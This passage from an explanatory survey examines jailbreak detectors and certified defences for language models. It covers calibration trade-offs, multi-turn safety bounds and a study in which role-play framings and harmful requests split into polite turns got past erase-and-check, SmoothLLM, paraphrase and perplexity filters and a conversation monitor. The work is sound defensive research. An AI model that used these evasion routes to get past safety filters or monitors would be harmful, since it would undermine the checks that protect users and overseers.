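Punjabi, in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, applied this idea to five filters. At their default settings, the filters flagged between 5% and 92% of paraphrases of harmless prompts. Calibration reduced false alarms to 11–23%, but detection of harmful prompts fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the filters detected only 10–14% of harmful prompts, about the same rate at which they flagged harmless ones. A filter can easily meet a limit on false alarms by flagging almost nothing. If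 the method compares a harmful prompt with equally harmful paraphrases, however, even a consistent filter should have a low detection rate, because nothing would make the original rank first.

The promised rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular filter may exceed it. According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), a method that aims for 10% false alarms has a non-negligible chance of exceeding 15% with 100 calibration examples, but is very unlikely to exceed 12% with 1,600. Calibration also can't add information missing from the scores. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proves that if a new source of prompts produces the same distribution of scores as a familiar one, no detector that uses only those scores can tell them apart.

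### Bounds for whole conversations

Each message in a conversation depends on earlier ones, so a tester can't treat the turns as independent trials. *Lumos* (2025), a system for writing statistical tests of language models, can treat each complete conversation as one trial. One of its specifications links risky questions with similar meanings into a network and draws conversations from it independently. A Clopper–Pearson confidence interval then bounds how often such conversations lead to a catastrophic answer. Because the network of questions is fixed, the bound wouldn't cover improvised follow-ups like those of the GAO investigators.

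Multiplying single-turn bounds together quickly weakens the guarantee for a whole conversation. If every turn is safe with a probability of at least 98%, the guarantee for 50 turns is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this by grouping similar parts of a conversation and giving changes between groups their own bound. Suppose 47 turns stay within a group and are each 99.9% safe, and three move between groups and are each 98% safe. The guarantee is then about 90%. This improvement requires the 99.9% figure to hold for every conversation the bound is meant to cover, including those where a user gradually works towards a harmful aim.

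### When the harm isn't in an added span

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences on prompts that mostly fall outside these guarantees. They collected 100 fluent prompts from more than 40 public sources. These prompts used role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings. In a separate test, they spread harmful requests over four-turn conversations. They ran six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, for a total of 13,800 records, and recorded their predictions of how each defence would fail before looking at the results.

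Without a defence, four of the models refused all 100 single prompts, Phi-4 complied with 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 complied with 56, for an average compliance rate of 13.3%. With erase-and-check, the average was 13.2% whether the procedure removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the text from the end. The 50% setting removed 198 tokens on average. These results don't contradict Kumar and colleagues' theorem, which requires that deleting the added text leave a request that the filter recognises as harmful. When the whole story conveys the request, no deletion from the end leaves such a request.

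The voting methods depend on similar conditions. SmoothLLM changes a few characters, which breaks a fragile string of symbols but not the plot of a story, and the average attack success rate with it was 15.2%. Paraphrasing the prompt preserves its harmful meaning, and the average success rate was 16.0%. A filter for statistically unusual text flagged none of 3,000 records, because the prompts read like ordinary English.

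Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences sometimes make models less safe. Their clearest example is Phi-4, whose attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. But the defence can't have caused some of the other increases. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, yet DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 11% with it. Variation between runs or an implementation problem must explain that increase, and either could also explain part of the Phi-4 result. The lack of any effect from deeper erasure is stronger evidence, because it follows from the missing condition in the theorem.

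A conversation monitor did no better. Its stopping rule provably detects a change almost as fast as any rule could, but only if harmful turns raise its running score on average. When users divided their requests into polite steps, the models gave harmful answers in 2,526 of 6,000 conversations. The monitor flagged 12.1% of those and 15.1% of the conversations that didn't end in a harmful answer. Pramod and colleagues' monitor had done far better, but on conversations with more openly harmful steps.

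### Which changes can have a guarantee

The available assurance depends on how exactly someone can describe the change.

| Change | By construction | Edit certificate | Sampling bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | If software can separate the request from the padding | For short padding around an intact request | For the kinds and lengths sampled |
| Reordering | For parts marked as independent | Only for very small rearrangements | For the orders sampled |
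| Repetition | At temperature 0, with arithmetic that ignores batch size | Not applicable, as the text doesn't change | For the chance of failure per run |
| Translation | If conversion returns identical text | None, as nearly every word changes | For the translator and languages sampled |
| Text moved into an image or speech | If transcription returns the exact words | None for the move itself | For the fonts, layouts or voices sampled |

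In principle, checking can cover padding of any length, provided the request stays in one piece, by running the filter on every continuous stretch of text up to a chosen maximum request length. For requests of up to 100 tokens in a 200,000-token prompt, that takes about 20 million checks. It would also flag many novels, since a crime story is likely to contain a stretch that looks like a harmful request on its own. Cutting the input into a few hundred pieces, as in *LongGuard*, takes far fewer checks, but a cut may fall in the middle of the request.

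A sampling bound may show that failure is unlikely on any one run, but even a small chance of failure adds up when the same request is repeated many times. A deterministic filter that classifies the request before the model answers gives a stronger guarantee, because it returns the same result every time.

Translating a request into another natural language and back may not restore its exact wording. If every input is first translated into English as a standard form, the judge no longer has to understand Yoruba, but it must treat slightly different English versions alike. A known code, such as the one Li and colleagues invented, is easier to handle because decoding returns the original text exactly. Glukhov and colleagues proved that no useful guarantee can cover every code at once if the judge sees only the output.

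When a typed request is moved into an image, a text filter gives the same verdict as before if transcription recovers every word, but a single misread word removes that guarantee. Delattre and colleagues' joint certificate doesn't help here, because it covers small changes to an existing picture and its text, whereas this change removes the whole request from the text and creates a new image.
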